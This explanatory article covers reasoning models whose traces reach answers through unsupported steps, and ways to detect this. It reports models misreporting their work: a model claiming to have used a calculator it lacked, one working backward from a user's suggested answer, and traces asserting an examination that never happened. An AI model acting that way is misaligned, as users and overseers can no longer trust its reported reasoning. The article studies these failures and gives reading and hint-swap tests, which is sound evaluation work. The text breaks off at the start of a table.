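# Plausible but wrong derivations in reasoning-model outputs: how to detect and measure answers guessed from a number in the prompt

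## What a plausible but wrong derivation is

A plausible but wrong derivation is a worked solution that reads well but reaches its answer through an unsupported step. The standard example is a primary-school arithmetic problem that predates language models: "A ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats. How old is the captain?"

Many children write 36. Their addition is right, and 36 is a believable age for a captain, but it is the number of animals on board. Nothing in the problem supports the step from "36 animals" to "36 years old." The only correct answer is that the captain's age can't be determined from the problem.

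### The captain's age in the classroom

The joke is Gustave Flaubert's. González Fernández (2020), in *Le bourdon mathématique de Flaubert*, notes that the French teacher Stella Baruk borrowed it for the title of her 1985 book on failure in school mathematics, *L'âge du capitaine*. The primary-school team of the IREM of Grenoble, a French institute for research on mathematics teaching, had already used it in research, which they describe in *Quel est l'âge du capitaine ?* (1980). The team had assumed that children check whether the numbers in a problem fit the question. To make sure, one member gave the sheep-and-goats problem to 97 pupils in the second and third years of primary school, and 76 of them worked out an age from the two numbers.

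The team then wrote six more problems of the same kind, such as one that gives a shepherd 125 sheep and 5 dogs and asks how old he is, and gave them to 13 classes. After each problem they asked, "What do you think of this problem?", to separate pupils who calculated without voicing doubt from those who calculated but remarked that something was odd. In the second and third years, 127 of 171 pupils gave an answer and voiced no doubt, 16 gave one with a doubt, and 20 replied that nobody could answer. In the fourth and fifth years, only 23 of 118 answered without a doubt, 13 answered with one, and 74 declined to answer.

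The results depend on whether the doubters are counted. *Quel est l'âge du capitaine ?* summarizes the table as about three quarters of the younger pupils and about a third of the older ones, but the first fraction excludes the doubters and the second includes them. Counted consistently, the figures are 74% and 19% without the doubters, or 84% and 31% with them, which is a large fall with age either way.

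*Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual explanation from mathematics education for why children do this. A pupil who solves a word problem properly first pictures the situation and then turns that picture into mathematics. Pupils who take the shortcut, which researchers call direct translation, skip the picture, pick out the numbers and key words, and go straight to an operation. The shortcut gives the right answer on most textbook exercises, so pupils have little reason to drop it. It fails when the answer depends on the details of the situation. For example, four planks of 2.5 metres contain 10 metres of wood but yield only eight planks of 1 metre, because the half-metre ends can't be glued together into a sound plank. The captain's age problem is the extreme case. Pupils may know that their answer is absurd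 and give it anyway, because in a mathematics lesson they are expected to answer with a number. The education researcher Alan Schoenfeld named this the "suspension of sensemaking".

One child in the Grenoble study was asked, "You have 10 red pencils in your left pocket, how old are you?" and answered 20. When the adult objected that the child knew this was false, the child agreed, but said it was the adult's fault for not giving the right numbers.

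Still, the pupils used some judgment in combining numbers. In one class of 28, nine pupils refused to give the age of a captain who had lost 10 of his 36 sheep overboard, but then said that a teacher whose classroom had 7 rows of 4 tables was 28. An interview with an older pupil about the shepherd shows how a pupil can arrive at such a number. Asked why they had divided 125 by 5, the pupil explained that 125 + 5 is 130, which is a bit big, and 125 − 5 is 120, which is also big, but 125 ÷ 5 is 25, which is all right.

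That pupil's written work would have been one clean line, 125 ÷ 5 = 25. A reader would look for a reason to divide. If the pupil's explanation is accurate, the pupil chose division because 25 looked like an age, which the written line doesn't show.

Pupils can also supply the missing premise themselves. Wu, in *26 sheep + 10 goats = a lot of flak*, reports that a school in Nanchong, in the Chinese province of Sichuan, set the same problem to its fifth-graders. One of them answered that the captain was 36 and, being quite narcissistic, kept as many animals as he had years. The answer follows from that premise, but the premise is not in the problem. It is obvious here because it is a joke, but a similar premise in the middle of two pages of algebra would be easier to miss. Language models also make the original mistake. In the tests by Strohmaier and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 still calculated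 an answer to 29% of the senseless problems.

### Reasoning models and their traces

A language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It repeatedly computes a probability for each possible next token, draws one according to those probabilities, and appends it to the text. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate working before it gives a final answer. This working is called the reasoning trace or chain of thought.

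According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, researchers noticed in 2022 that models did better on simple logic and mathematics when the prompt contained worked examples or just an instruction to think step by step. Starting with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers trained models to write out such working without being asked. One way this trace can help is by becoming part of the text that the model continues from. For example, a model computing 3 × 4 − 2 can write "3 × 4 = 12" and then only has to subtract 2, instead of finding 10 in one step. Researchers don't seriously dispute that the method raises accuracy.

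OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw traces of their reasoning models. When OpenAI released the reasoning behind its 2026 solution of the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, the text was a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model. A summary may contain an unsupported step that is not in the trace, or hide a gap that is. Anyone examining "model reasoning" therefore first needs to establish whether it is a raw trace or a summary.

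### Correct, valid, faithful

Suppose a user asks a model for 17 × 6 and adds "I got 102". The model writes that 10 × 6 = 60, that 7 × 6 = 42, and that the total is 102.

The answer is correct, as a pocket calculator can confirm. The derivation is also valid, meaning that every step the answer rests on follows from the problem or from earlier valid steps, and anyone can check this line by line. It is much harder to tell whether the trace is faithful, meaning that it reports the influences and steps that actually produced the answer. The model may have got 102 from the multiplication, or it may have taken 102 from the user and written out a multiplication that played no part in the answer. The trace would contain the same words in both cases, so telling them apart requires an experiment, such as one in which the user suggests a different number.

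A trace can also be faithful without containing a valid derivation. If the model had written "the user got 102, so I will answer 102", the trace might be a faithful account of a guess. A good deal of confusion about model reasoning comes from treating a judgment about one of these properties as a judgment about another.

A reader can judge only correctness and validity from the text, and these combine in four ways. The following problem contains one irrelevant number, Anna's age: *Anna, who is 9, has 3 boxes of 4 pens each and loses 2 pens. How many pens does she have left?* The correct answer is 10.

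| | Valid derivation | Invalid derivation |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer** | 3 × 4 = 12, and 12 − 2 = 10. Answer: 10. | 4 + 4 = 8, and 8 + 2 = 10. Answer: 10. |
| **Wrong answer** | 3 × 4 = 12 pens before the loss. Answer: 12. | 3 × 4 = 12, and after the loss 9 remain. Answer: 9. |

The bottom right cell shows the same error as the captain's age problem, but it is harder to spot. The 9 is Anna's age, which a correct solution never uses. Because the trace opens with a correct multiplication and mentions the loss, a hurried reader may well accept the 9.

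The bottom left cell is for traces that use the problem's facts properly but report the wrong quantity at the end. In the example, sound steps lead to a true result, 12 pens before the loss, but the problem asks for a different quantity. If the trace had instead started from 2 boxes where the problem has 3, its first step would contradict the problem, and the derivation would be invalid. Graders who have not agreed on this distinction beforehand will sort the same trace differently.

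A response can also land in that cell through no fault of the model. "Wrong" usually means "different from the reference answer", the answer that a benchmark or an examiner holds to be correct, and some reference answers are mistaken. If the answer key for Anna's pens had 14 because someone added instead of subtracting, a flawless derivation of 10 would count as an error. Defective questions have the same effect. Strohmaier and colleagues drew 100 problems at random from SVAMP, a widely used collection of school word problems, and found that nine had missing information or an impossible context, though they had expected all 100 to be ordinary exercises. A program that compares replies with the number in the key will mark a model wrong for correctly pointing out such a defect.

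### Why a right answer can hide a bad derivation

The top right cell holds the false positives, which are solutions with a correct final answer and an invalid derivation. In the example, the trace leaves out one box and adds the lost pens instead of subtracting them, and the two mistakes cancel. With 5 pens in each box they would not cancel, because the right answer is 13 and the same method gives 5 + 5 + 2 = 12.

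A wrong derivation that reaches the correct answer is the hardest kind to notice, because there is no mismatch with the answer key to make somebody go back over the working. If the key has 10 and the model answers 10, an automatic comparison records a success, and a human reader who already knows the answer tends to read the steps as leading there. Outside a benchmark there is normally no reference answer, so a plausible but wrong 9 is about as well hidden. Researchers in Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University have observed such false positives, according to Quanta Magazine. They trained a model only on correct traces, and it still occasionally produced invalid ones, some of them next to a correct solution.

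A wrong derivation does not show that the model guessed its answer. A model does a large amount of computation for every token it writes, and the words of the trace need not describe that computation. Researchers at New York University showed in 2024 that strings of dots could serve in place of a readable chain of thought. Dots contain no derivation, so any useful work took place in the model's internal calculations. Kambhampati's group similarly found that replacing a model's correct traces with incorrect or irrelevant ones did not hurt its performance on a formal reasoning task.

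Researchers disagree about how far these findings apply to the largest commercial models. Those interviewed by Quanta Magazine accept that negative results, particularly from small open models, may not transfer. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI maintains that the company's model reasons as a human would. Kambhampati suspects that the process is closer to approximate recall from the training data, with the trace helping to trigger that recall. On either view, an invalid trace shows that the text fails to justify the answer, but not whether the model computed the answer through steps it did not write down, recalled it, or reached it by luck.

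### Rewards for the final answer

One reason to expect false positives is the way developers train reasoning models. In the basic form of the method, the model writes several attempts at a problem whose answer is known, and a program compares each final answer with the reference answer. An attempt that matches receives a reward of 1, and any other attempt receives 0. The training procedure then adjusts the model so that text like the rewarded attempts becomes more probable. This is called an outcome reward. For a trace $t$, final answer $a$ and reference answer $a^*$, the reward is $r(t, a) = 1$ if $a = a^*$ and 0 otherwise, so it doesn't depend on the steps in the trace. Both attempts in the top row of the table therefore receive 1, and training makes "4 + 4 = 8, and 8 + 2 = 10" more probable along with the proper solution. The sound working that ends in 12 receives 0, as does the attempt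 that ends in Anna's age. A guess that is right one time in four receives an average reward of 0.25, whatever steps the model writes around it. The method is attractive because nobody has to read the working, and mathematics and programming offer plenty of problems with answers that a machine can check. (Formal proofs are a special case, because the steps are the answer and the program checks all of them.) The reward also doesn't depend on whether the trace is faithful. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic who worked on Anthropic's first reasoning models, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts reinforcement learning, the family of training methods that includes outcome rewards, gives models any incentive to write faithful traces.

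## Finding the step where the answer appears without support

An outcome reward checks only the final answer, so finding a bad derivation is left to whoever reads the trace. Reading backwards from the answer works better than reading from the top, because in forward order each line looks like a natural continuation of the one before.

### A reading procedure

1. Mark the first place in the trace where the final answer occurs as the quantity the problem asks for.
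2. Write down what would have to be true for the answer to follow at that point.
3. Look for each of those facts in the problem and in the earlier lines of the trace.
4. If a fact is missing or false, name the kind of gap.

In the wrong solution for Anna's pens, "3 × 4 = 12, and after the loss 9 remain", the 9 first appears in "9 remain". Getting 9 from 12 requires a loss of 3 pens, but Anna loses only 2 in the problem, and no earlier line gives a reason for 3, so the step is unsupported. The 9 probably came from Anna's age, but reading the solution isn't enough to confirm that.

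The reader should make the list in step 2 before starting the search in step 3. Without the list, they will tend to accept whatever the earlier lines contain as the reason and overlook what is missing.

Competition problems often ask for m + n, where m/n is a probability in lowest terms. The number to trace is then the fraction rather than the final sum, because a wrong fraction can give the right sum. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which the correct probability is 7/22 and a wrong method gives 9/20, so the answer is 29 either way.

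Long traces also contain attempts that the model drops. A slip such as "1 + 1 = 3, wait, 1 + 1 = 2" does no harm, because the answer doesn't depend on it. If a problem asks for all solutions, the list needs two entries: that the proposed answer satisfies the conditions, and that nothing else does. Readers and models tend to omit the second.

### Kinds of gap

Mang and colleagues supply six names to use in the last step of the procedure, each for a way that faulty working can still reach the correct answer. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, with an outcome reward and collected 680 of its solutions, four for each of 170 problems from four mathematics benchmarks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of categories. Four PhD students then read the solutions, decided which were false positives, and sorted those by the draft list, to which they could add new kinds.

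| Kind | What happens | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected operational preconditions | The model applies an operation without checking that it is legitimate | Dividing by x without ruling out x = 0, where the true solution is x = 2 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | An unsound method happens to give the right number | "Cancelling" the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralization | The model tests a few cases and asserts the general rule | n² + n is even for n = 1, 2, 3, "so it is always even" | 21 |
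| Miracle steps | The correct expression follows confused or invalid steps, with no derivation | After some muddled lines, x = 1003 | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | The model assumes a special case that happens to be the right one | Assuming that the triangle with the largest area is equilateral | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | An error doesn't affect the final answer | Getting x = −5 for x = 5 when the question asks for \|x\| | 15 |

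One solution can have several of these faults, so the total of 131 is not a count of solutions.

Some kinds of faulty step are much more serious than others. If a derivation divides by x without showing that x can't be 0, one extra line can fix it, provided x really can't be 0. A miracle step can't be fixed this way because the answer appears without any reasoning to support it. Mang and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the model solves a wrong equation, gets x = −827, and writes the correct x = 73 on the next line.

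In some cases of outcome irrelevance, the derivation is valid. One problem in the study takes a point through a three-part process (reflect it in the x-axis, move it up 2, reflect it in the y-axis) six times, gives the final position (−7, −1), and asks where the point started. One solution proves that doing the process twice returns any point to its original position, so six times does too, and the start was (−7, −1). It then adds a check and writes (7, 1) in it instead of (7, 3). Mang and colleagues discuss this slip as a false positive, but the answer doesn't depend on the check.

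Another model's solution to the same problem reaches the right answer by a numerical coincidence. It undoes the three parts of each round one at a time but counts each part as a whole round. After six parts, it has labelled six earlier positions and reached (−7, −1), but it has undone only two rounds. The answer is still right because two and six are both even. A reader who checks only that there are six labels would miss the error. Writing down "the whole process, undone six times" first gives the reader a better chance of noticing that each label covers a third of a round.

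The fullest example in the study is a competition problem about functions. It asks for all pairs of functions f and g, from the positive integers to the positive integers, that satisfy

$$f(n+1) - g(n+1) + 1 = f^{g(n)+1}(n) + g^{f(n)}(n)$$

for every n. Here $f^k(n)$ means applying f to n a total of k times, so $f^2(n) = f(f(n))$. The only solution is f(n) = n, g(n) = 1.

The model first tries f(n) = n with g(n) = n, puts in n = 1, and gets 1 on the left and 2 on the right. It tries f(n) = n + 1 with g(n) = n and gets 2 and 4. Then, under the heading "Try a different approach", it substitutes f(n) = n and g(n) = 1. At n = 1 this gives 2 = 2, and the model concludes that the pair is a solution.

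That substitution is the step to mark, because nothing before it points to this pair rather than any other. The answer follows only if the pair satisfies the equation for every n and no other pair does. The first condition is easy to prove, since both sides equal n + 1, but the model checks only n = 1. For the second, it puts g(n) = 1 into the equation and correctly gets $f^2(n) + 1 = f(n+1)$. It then reads $f^2(n)$ as n² and arrives at n² + 1 = n + 1, which it writes is not true for all n. Taken at face value, this refutes the model's own answer, yet the next sentence of the output gives that answer as the only solution.

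Mang and colleagues find three kinds of gap here: a miracle step where the pair appears, an inductive overgeneralization in the test at n = 1, and outcome irrelevance in the misread square. The last label seems too lenient, since the error leaves the final answer unchanged only because the model does not use the result it has just derived.

### Guesses and conjectures

An answer that appears in a trace without support can be harmless, depending on how it is presented and what comes afterwards.

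A model that can't find a way to solve a problem might end its trace with "I think the answer is 47" without having derived 47. The answer may be wrong, but anyone who reads the trace can see that it is a guess. If the reply to the user contains only the 47, someone who reads only the reply can't tell that it was a guess.

A guess that the trace presents as a derived result gives no warning at all. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, call this an unfaithful illogical shortcut. Their example comes from the 2024 Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. The problem asks for which positive integers n there are positive integers a, b and c with

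$$2a^n + 3b^n = 4c^n.$$

The answer is n = 1 only. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, gives an example for n = 1 (with b and c swapped). For n = 2, it tries a = 1 and b = 2 and finds no whole number c that fits. It then reports that "after careful examination of the constraints" it has found no solutions for any n ≥ 2.

The trace contains no such examination. Ruling out every n from 2 upwards requires an argument that covers infinitely many cases, but the trace contains only one failed attempt at one exponent. The phrase about careful examination takes the place of the missing argument, which makes it worse than a bare guess. When a trace includes phrases like "clear" or "a detailed analysis shows", the reader should check whether the analysis is there.

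A conjecture that the model presents as one and later proves is not an error. Mathematicians often guess, and some methods require it. For example, a proof by induction can't start until somebody has a formula to prove. Validity depends on what supports the answer, not on the order in which the model wrote things down.

A problem from Mang and colleagues makes the difference visible. It asks how many pairs of positive real numbers (a, b) satisfy

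$$(1+2a)(2+2b)(2a+b) = 32ab.$$

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 found the correct pair by trial, reported that some other attempts had failed, and claimed there was only one pair. The claim is true, but the failed attempts don't support it.

A sound solution could begin in the same way. Suppose a model tries a = 1/2 and b = 1 and finds that both sides are 16. It writes, "I suspect this is the only pair", and then recalls that the sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product, with equality only when the two numbers are equal. Applied to the three brackets, this gives

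$$(1+2a)(2+2b)(2a+b) \;\ge\; 2\sqrt{2a}\cdot 4\sqrt{b}\cdot 2\sqrt{2ab} \;=\; 32ab.$$

The two sides can be equal only if 1 = 2a, 2 = 2b and 2a = b, so the only possible pair is a = 1/2 and b = 1. The pair still first appeared without support, and the reading procedure would still mark the line with the trial. But the proof doesn't use the trial, so the answer no longer depends on it.

A practical test is therefore to delete the guess and check whether the rest of the trace still establishes the answer. The inequality passes, but the Putnam trace fails because deleting the guess leaves hardly anything. The test also catches circular arguments, in which a "proof" uses the guessed value as an unstated premise. If the task is only to find one number with a certain property, substituting the guess and confirming that it works is a sufficient proof, however the model arrived at it.

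### Warning signs in the text

A disguised guess reads like a derivation, so it helps to know which features of a trace tend to accompany one. For *FAITHCOT-BENCH* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), two experts read more than 1,000 traces from four models, on questions of logic, mathematics, general knowledge and biology, and marked those they judged unfaithful. They attributed 42% of the marked traces to post-hoc reasoning, in which the steps justify an answer that was already settled, and 58% to spurious reasoning chains, whose steps sound coherent but don't connect the question to the answer.

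Shen and colleagues group eight warning signs under these two causes. The most frequent is step skipping, at 24%, followed by what they call selective explanation bias, at 20%. Weak justification and analysis that comes after the answer are rarer. The reading procedure is best at finding step skipping, because a skipped step is an item on the list with no match in the trace. Selective explanation bias is harder to catch, since every fact on the list may be present and the fault lies in what the trace leaves out.

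The experts could not see the process inside the model, and Shen and colleagues describe the warning signs as substitutes for it. So "unfaithful" here means that the text appears not to report how the model got its answer. The label still gives information that correctness doesn't. Of 790 traces with a correct answer, the experts judged 185 (23%) unfaithful. Of 393 with a wrong answer, they judged 189 faithful, because a trace can accurately report mistaken reasoning.

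Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, used similar labels on a larger scale, with OpenAI's GPT-4o annotating 15,282 traces from 15 small open models, some of which also process images. Their label "lucky guess" means a correct answer with wrong reasoning, which is close to a false positive. "Post-hoc rationalization" means reasoning the model worked out backward from the answer. On the three text benchmarks, which cover logic, mathematics and general knowledge, reasoning models and ordinary models compared as follows.

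| Benchmark | Type of model | Lucky guess | Post-hoc rationalization | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA2 (logic) | Reasoning | 4.4% | 33.1% | 54.1% |
| | Ordinary | 11.8% | 34.8% | 58.4% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | Reasoning | 7.9% | 22.9% | 81.4% |
| | Ordinary | 3.6% | 14.2% | 74.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | Reasoning | 6.6% | 40.0% | 51.4% |
| | Ordinary | 2.7% | 23.2% | 51.5% |

Among the text traces, those with the post-hoc label were correct 25% of the time, compared with 76% for those without it. GPT-4o had access to the reference answer when it assigned the labels, which may have made it more likely to label the reasoning behind a wrong answer as reverse-engineered. The gap therefore probably overstates how well the label would work for someone who doesn't know the answer.

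The post-hoc rationalization label was a poor guide to which models were more accurate. On MMLU-Pro, reasoning and non-reasoning models were equally accurate, although GPT-4o applied the label to 40% of the reasoning models' traces and 23% of the others'. On MATH-500, the reasoning models' traces received the label more often, but those models were also more accurate. The label was also a poor guide to accuracy in a prompting experiment by Nyandwi and colleagues. When they told a small reasoning model to express doubt at every step on MATH-500, the share of traces with the label fell from 29% to 26%, and accuracy fell from 85% to 80%. When they instead told it to match its confidence to the strength of its reasoning and to watch for missing information, the share fell to 25% and accuracy rose to 91%.

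The lucky-guess label can help identify which features of the text accompany a lucky guess, but it can't predict whether an answer is correct, because correctness is part of its definition. In the text traces, GPT-4o found open expressions of doubt in 45% of lucky guesses and 16% of sound solutions. Hedging is therefore a reason to look closer, but its absence doesn't show that a solution is sound, since more than half of the lucky guesses contained none.

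In the study's figures, confidence calibration looks like a much better sign. The term means that the certainty a model expresses matches the strength of its reasoning, and GPT-4o found it in 3% of lucky guesses and 96% of sound solutions. But a judge has to assess the reasoning before it can tell whether the confidence fits, and a judge that could do that reliably would already have found the unsupported step.

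### How often capable models do it

Mang and colleagues trained a small model, with 4 billion parameters, and larger models might not have the same problem. Arcuschin and colleagues looked for shortcuts in six models, one reasoning model and one ordinary model each from Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba. They used 215 Putnam problems whose answers are hard to guess, leaving out yes-or-no questions.

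The researchers kept only solutions with a correct final answer, because a wrong answer may come from an ordinary mistake. A language model then picked out the steps on which the written argument depends. Finally, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered eight yes-or-no questions about each of those steps, and the researchers checked by hand every solution in which a step met all eight criteria. They also confirmed that the traces contained no acknowledgement of the flaw.

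Arcuschin and colleagues report a baseline of 18.8% for solutions with such a shortcut. In all three pairs, the reasoning model had fewer, and the gap between the two types of model was about 17 percentage points. When the researchers reran the models on problems that had already produced a confirmed shortcut, 65% of the new solutions also had one, so some problems seem especially likely to produce them.

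The researchers call the shortcuts unfaithful partly because the strongest models could recognize them. In a new conversation, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the same steps in their own solutions to be clearly illogical. This shows that a model can identify the flaw when asked about the specific step. It may not have detected the flaw while writing, just as people find mistakes on rereading that they missed the first time. The step is invalid whether or not the model detected the flaw as it wrote.

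Mang and colleagues tested four leading models of 2025 on 32 questions, chosen because their small model had found the correct answer to each at least once in 32 attempts, but only ever with faulty working. Each model gave one solution per question, and human annotators graded the solutions. The denominators differ between models, apparently because they count only the questions that each model answered correctly.

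| Model | False positives | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 4 of 29 | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 of 27 | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (thinking) | 11 of 26 | 42% |
| o4-mini | 12 of 25 | 48% |

These rates can't be generalized to mathematics as a whole, because every question had already misled another model. With about 27 solutions per model, the bottom two could easily swap places. o4-mini's solutions were also very terse, which made some hard to judge and, as Mang and colleagues note, may have raised its rate.

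The stronger models' errors are more informative. On a problem about the 2023rd row of a triangle of numbers, Gemini and Claude calculated values until one repeated, then declared the sequence periodic without proof. On a geometry problem about two rectangles, all four models overlooked that four points on a line could lie in different orders. On the equation with 32ab, GPT-5 simplified without considering a zero denominator. Many students make similar lapses in rigour, which are very different from writing x = −827 and then x = 73, but a single false-positive rate counts both kinds of error together.

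### Rewarding the steps as well as the answer

If outcome rewards reinforce bad derivations that happen to reach the right answer, a reward that also depends on the steps should produce fewer of them. Mang and colleagues tried such a reward. For each training problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a 10-point rubric listing what any sound solution has to establish. They trained a second small model to grade solutions against the rubric, then replaced the outcome reward with its grade, scaled to between 0 and 1, and kept the rest of the training the same.

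A marking scheme for one problem is much like the list in step 2 of the reading procedure, and there is some evidence that being specific helps. The rubric model detected false positives with an F1 score of 0.69, against 0.55 for Qwen3-4B with only a general description of the six kinds. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of cases found. Only the rubric model was trained for the task, so specificity may not explain the whole difference. Of the solutions the rubric model gave full marks, 18% were still false positives.

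The main result is for 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American school math competition. The researchers let each model attempt every problem up to 1,024 times and counted the problems with at least one correct answer whose working Gemini accepted. This share rose from 26.7% (about 8 problems) with the outcome reward to 62.6% (about 19) with rubrics. The share with at least one correct answer of any kind also rose, from 57.9% to 83.9%. Most of the gain therefore came from reaching correct answers on more problems, and about 10 points came from a smaller gap between the two shares.

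The mix of errors changed too. In Gemini's counts, miracle steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50, and neglected preconditions fell from 232 to 113. Outcome irrelevance rose from 67 to 118. Mang and colleagues attribute this rise to longer solutions, which leave more room for harmless slips.

Two things weaken the 71% figure. The counts leave out every solution to which Gemini gave full marks on the rubric, on the grounds that a rubric reward can't help there. But training on rubrics pushes a model towards full marks, so the false positives that remain after training are also more likely to be left out of the count. Gemini also graded more strictly than the human graders did. It caught 295 of the 304 false positives they had found, but it also rejected 93 of the 555 solutions they considered sound.

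The human grades from that comparison show a smaller improvement. Human graders judged 152 of the outcome-trained model's 403 correct answers (38%) to be false positives, compared with 153 of 457 (33%) for the rubric-trained model. The rubric reward probably suppresses the crudest jumps to an answer, but many correct answers still lacked a sound derivation.

### Where the unsupported answer comes from

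In a miracle step, the model arrives at the right answer even though the working doesn't lead there. To investigate how this happens, Mang and colleagues tested whether their outcome-trained model could produce the answers without any working. They made it give only a final answer and used beam search, which keeps track of the most probable continuations, to list its 64 leading candidates for each problem.

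The correct answer was among the 64 for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. The figure was 83% for problems where the model had produced a miracle step and 63% for other false positives. This test is generous because the correct answer counts even if it comes 64th. But AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 different blind guesses would include the right one only 6.4% of the time. The model therefore has some access to the answer before it writes any steps.

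Mang and colleagues think memorization is a significant part of the explanation. In their view, the problem and its answer were in the model's original training data, and the model can reproduce the answer but not the solution, so it gives that answer when its own derivation fails. They argue against three other explanations.

The problems might be easy enough to solve without written working. One reply is that the model gets fewer than 20% of such competition problems right in a single attempt, even with working. That argument is weaker than it seems, because the average is poor evidence about the particular problems the model solved, and it is harder to get a problem right in one attempt than with 64 candidates.

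There is good evidence that the model was not just guessing from a small set of possible answers. AIME answers are limited to a thousand whole numbers, but the benchmarks also include answers such as $2^{1009}$, intervals and functions, and the model recalled these at comparable rates.

The model might also estimate the answer from cues in the question. One reply is that the model seems to draw on knowledge relevant to the problem, because the 64 candidates differ from problem to problem and are neither small round numbers nor spread evenly over the range.

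The paper's own example can also be read as the model guessing from a number in the prompt rather than remembering the answer. An AIME problem asks for how many whole numbers up to 2024 the second player can force a win in a game. The answer is 809, and the candidates include 1012, 506, 1518, 675, 1350, 404 and 809, along with 807, 808 and 810. Half of 2024 is 1012, a quarter is 506 and three quarters is 1518. A third is about 675, two thirds about 1350, a fifth about 405, and two fifths about 810. A model that remembered the answer would have little reason to list all of these. They look more like estimates made by taking simple fractions of 2024, one of which is correct.

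Mang and colleagues acknowledge that the link between miracle steps and memory is only a correlation and that estimation may contribute. The difference between 83% and 63% may also rest on few cases. If the probe used the 21 miracle steps that the annotators labelled, the difference is about four problems.

Memory can't explain every shortcut. Arcuschin and colleagues repeated their search on the 2024 Putnam, which took place after their models' training data ended. The search flagged 17 solutions, and the researchers read them and confirmed 14 as shortcuts. One was the solution to the equation with $4c^n$, where the model could get its answer, n = 1, by trying small cases, without remembering the problem.

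For the game problem, replacing 2024 with another number can help distinguish the two explanations. Estimates built from fractions of that number should change with it, whereas a memorized 809 should stay the same.

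## Testing whether a suggested answer produced the result

Changing a number in the prompt can also show whether a model took its answer from the user. People often ask a model to check a result they already have, so the prompt contains a candidate answer, or hint. If the model's working ends at the same number, the model may have derived it or may have arranged the working to reach it.

### A cosine worked out from the answer

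In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found a model arranging its working in this way. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, the company's small commercial model, a problem that involved finding cos(23423) and multiplying it by 5. The user in the prompt claimed to have worked it out by hand and got 4. The model can't calculate that cosine directly, but it gave the value as 0.8 and multiplied by 5 to get 4.

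Nothing in the working supports the 0.8, so the reading procedure would flag it. The number is also wrong, but not far off. In radians, cos(23423) is about 0.755. In degrees, 23,423 is 65 full turns plus 23 degrees, so the cosine is about 0.921. A forgiving reader might read 0.8 as 0.755 rounded to one decimal place. The final 4 might also match an answer key rounded to a whole number, because 5 × 0.755 is about 3.8.

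Lindsey and colleagues compared this prompt with two others.

| Problem | Suggested answer | What the model appears to have done |
|---|---|---|
| cos(23423) | None | Guessed, while claiming to have used a calculator |
| cos(23423) | 4 | Divided 4 by 5 to get a cosine of 0.8 |
| √0.64 | Yes | Took the square root of 64 and got the right answer |

Claude 3.5 Haiku had no calculator, so its claim in the first case was false. Lindsey and colleagues call this bullshitting, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making something up without regard for the truth. They call the second case motivated reasoning, and only the third trace is faithful.

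These descriptions are based on the model's internal calculations, which are long lists of numbers. Each number usually contributes to many unrelated concepts, so the lists are very hard to read. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for part of the model. It does roughly the same calculations with 30 million "features", many of which respond to something recognizable, such as the digit 4 or division by 5. An attribution graph shows which features were active for one prompt and how much each contributed to the others and to the next token.

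In the graph for the hinted cosine, the 8 in "0.8" traces back to the 4 in the user's message and to the 5 that the model will multiply by. Together these activate features for 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8, which make "8" a likely next digit. In the graph for the square root, the 8 comes from the root of 64. The graph for the cosine without a hint shows no sign of a real calculation.

An attribution graph describes the substitute model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed groups of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself while it was answering. Suppressing the features for "4 ÷ 5 = 0.8" or for saying "8" made responses beginning with 8 less likely. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 also moved the model away from 0.8. The user's number was therefore one of the causes of the 0.8.

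They also tried changing the number the user suggested, a test that requires no access to the model's internals. On the cosine problem, the working consistently ended at the new number. On the square root problem, Claude 3.5 Haiku still got 8 from 64 and always gave the correct answer, with some second-guessing along the way.

Lindsey and colleagues attach several caveats. Their method gives a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the cases they publish are successes. The graphs show no calculation of the cosine when the prompt contains no hint, but this is weak evidence because the graphs are incomplete and the model may have made a partly informed guess, since cosines of random numbers tend to be close to 1 or −1. The prompts were artificial, and the researchers had a good idea of what they would find. The graphs also don't explain why the model used the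 user's number. The case shows that a model can work backwards from a hint, but it doesn't show how often models do so.

### Running the test on one problem

Most people who want to check an answer can't look inside the model, but they can change the hint. A full test has four conditions:

1. Ask the question without a hint.
2. Add a wrong answer as a hint, and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged.
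3. Replace the hint with a different wrong answer.
4. Replace it with the correct answer.

The tester should run each condition several times, since a model can give different answers to the same prompt. For every run, they should record the final answer and any statement in the trace that the model relied on the hint.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A right triangle has legs of 5 cm and 12 cm, so its third side is 13 cm and its perimeter is 30 cm. The prompt also contains a false line of working, "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". A model might copy the 32 and present it as its own sum. The second wrong hint could be 34.

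| No hint | Hint of 32 | Hint of 34 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
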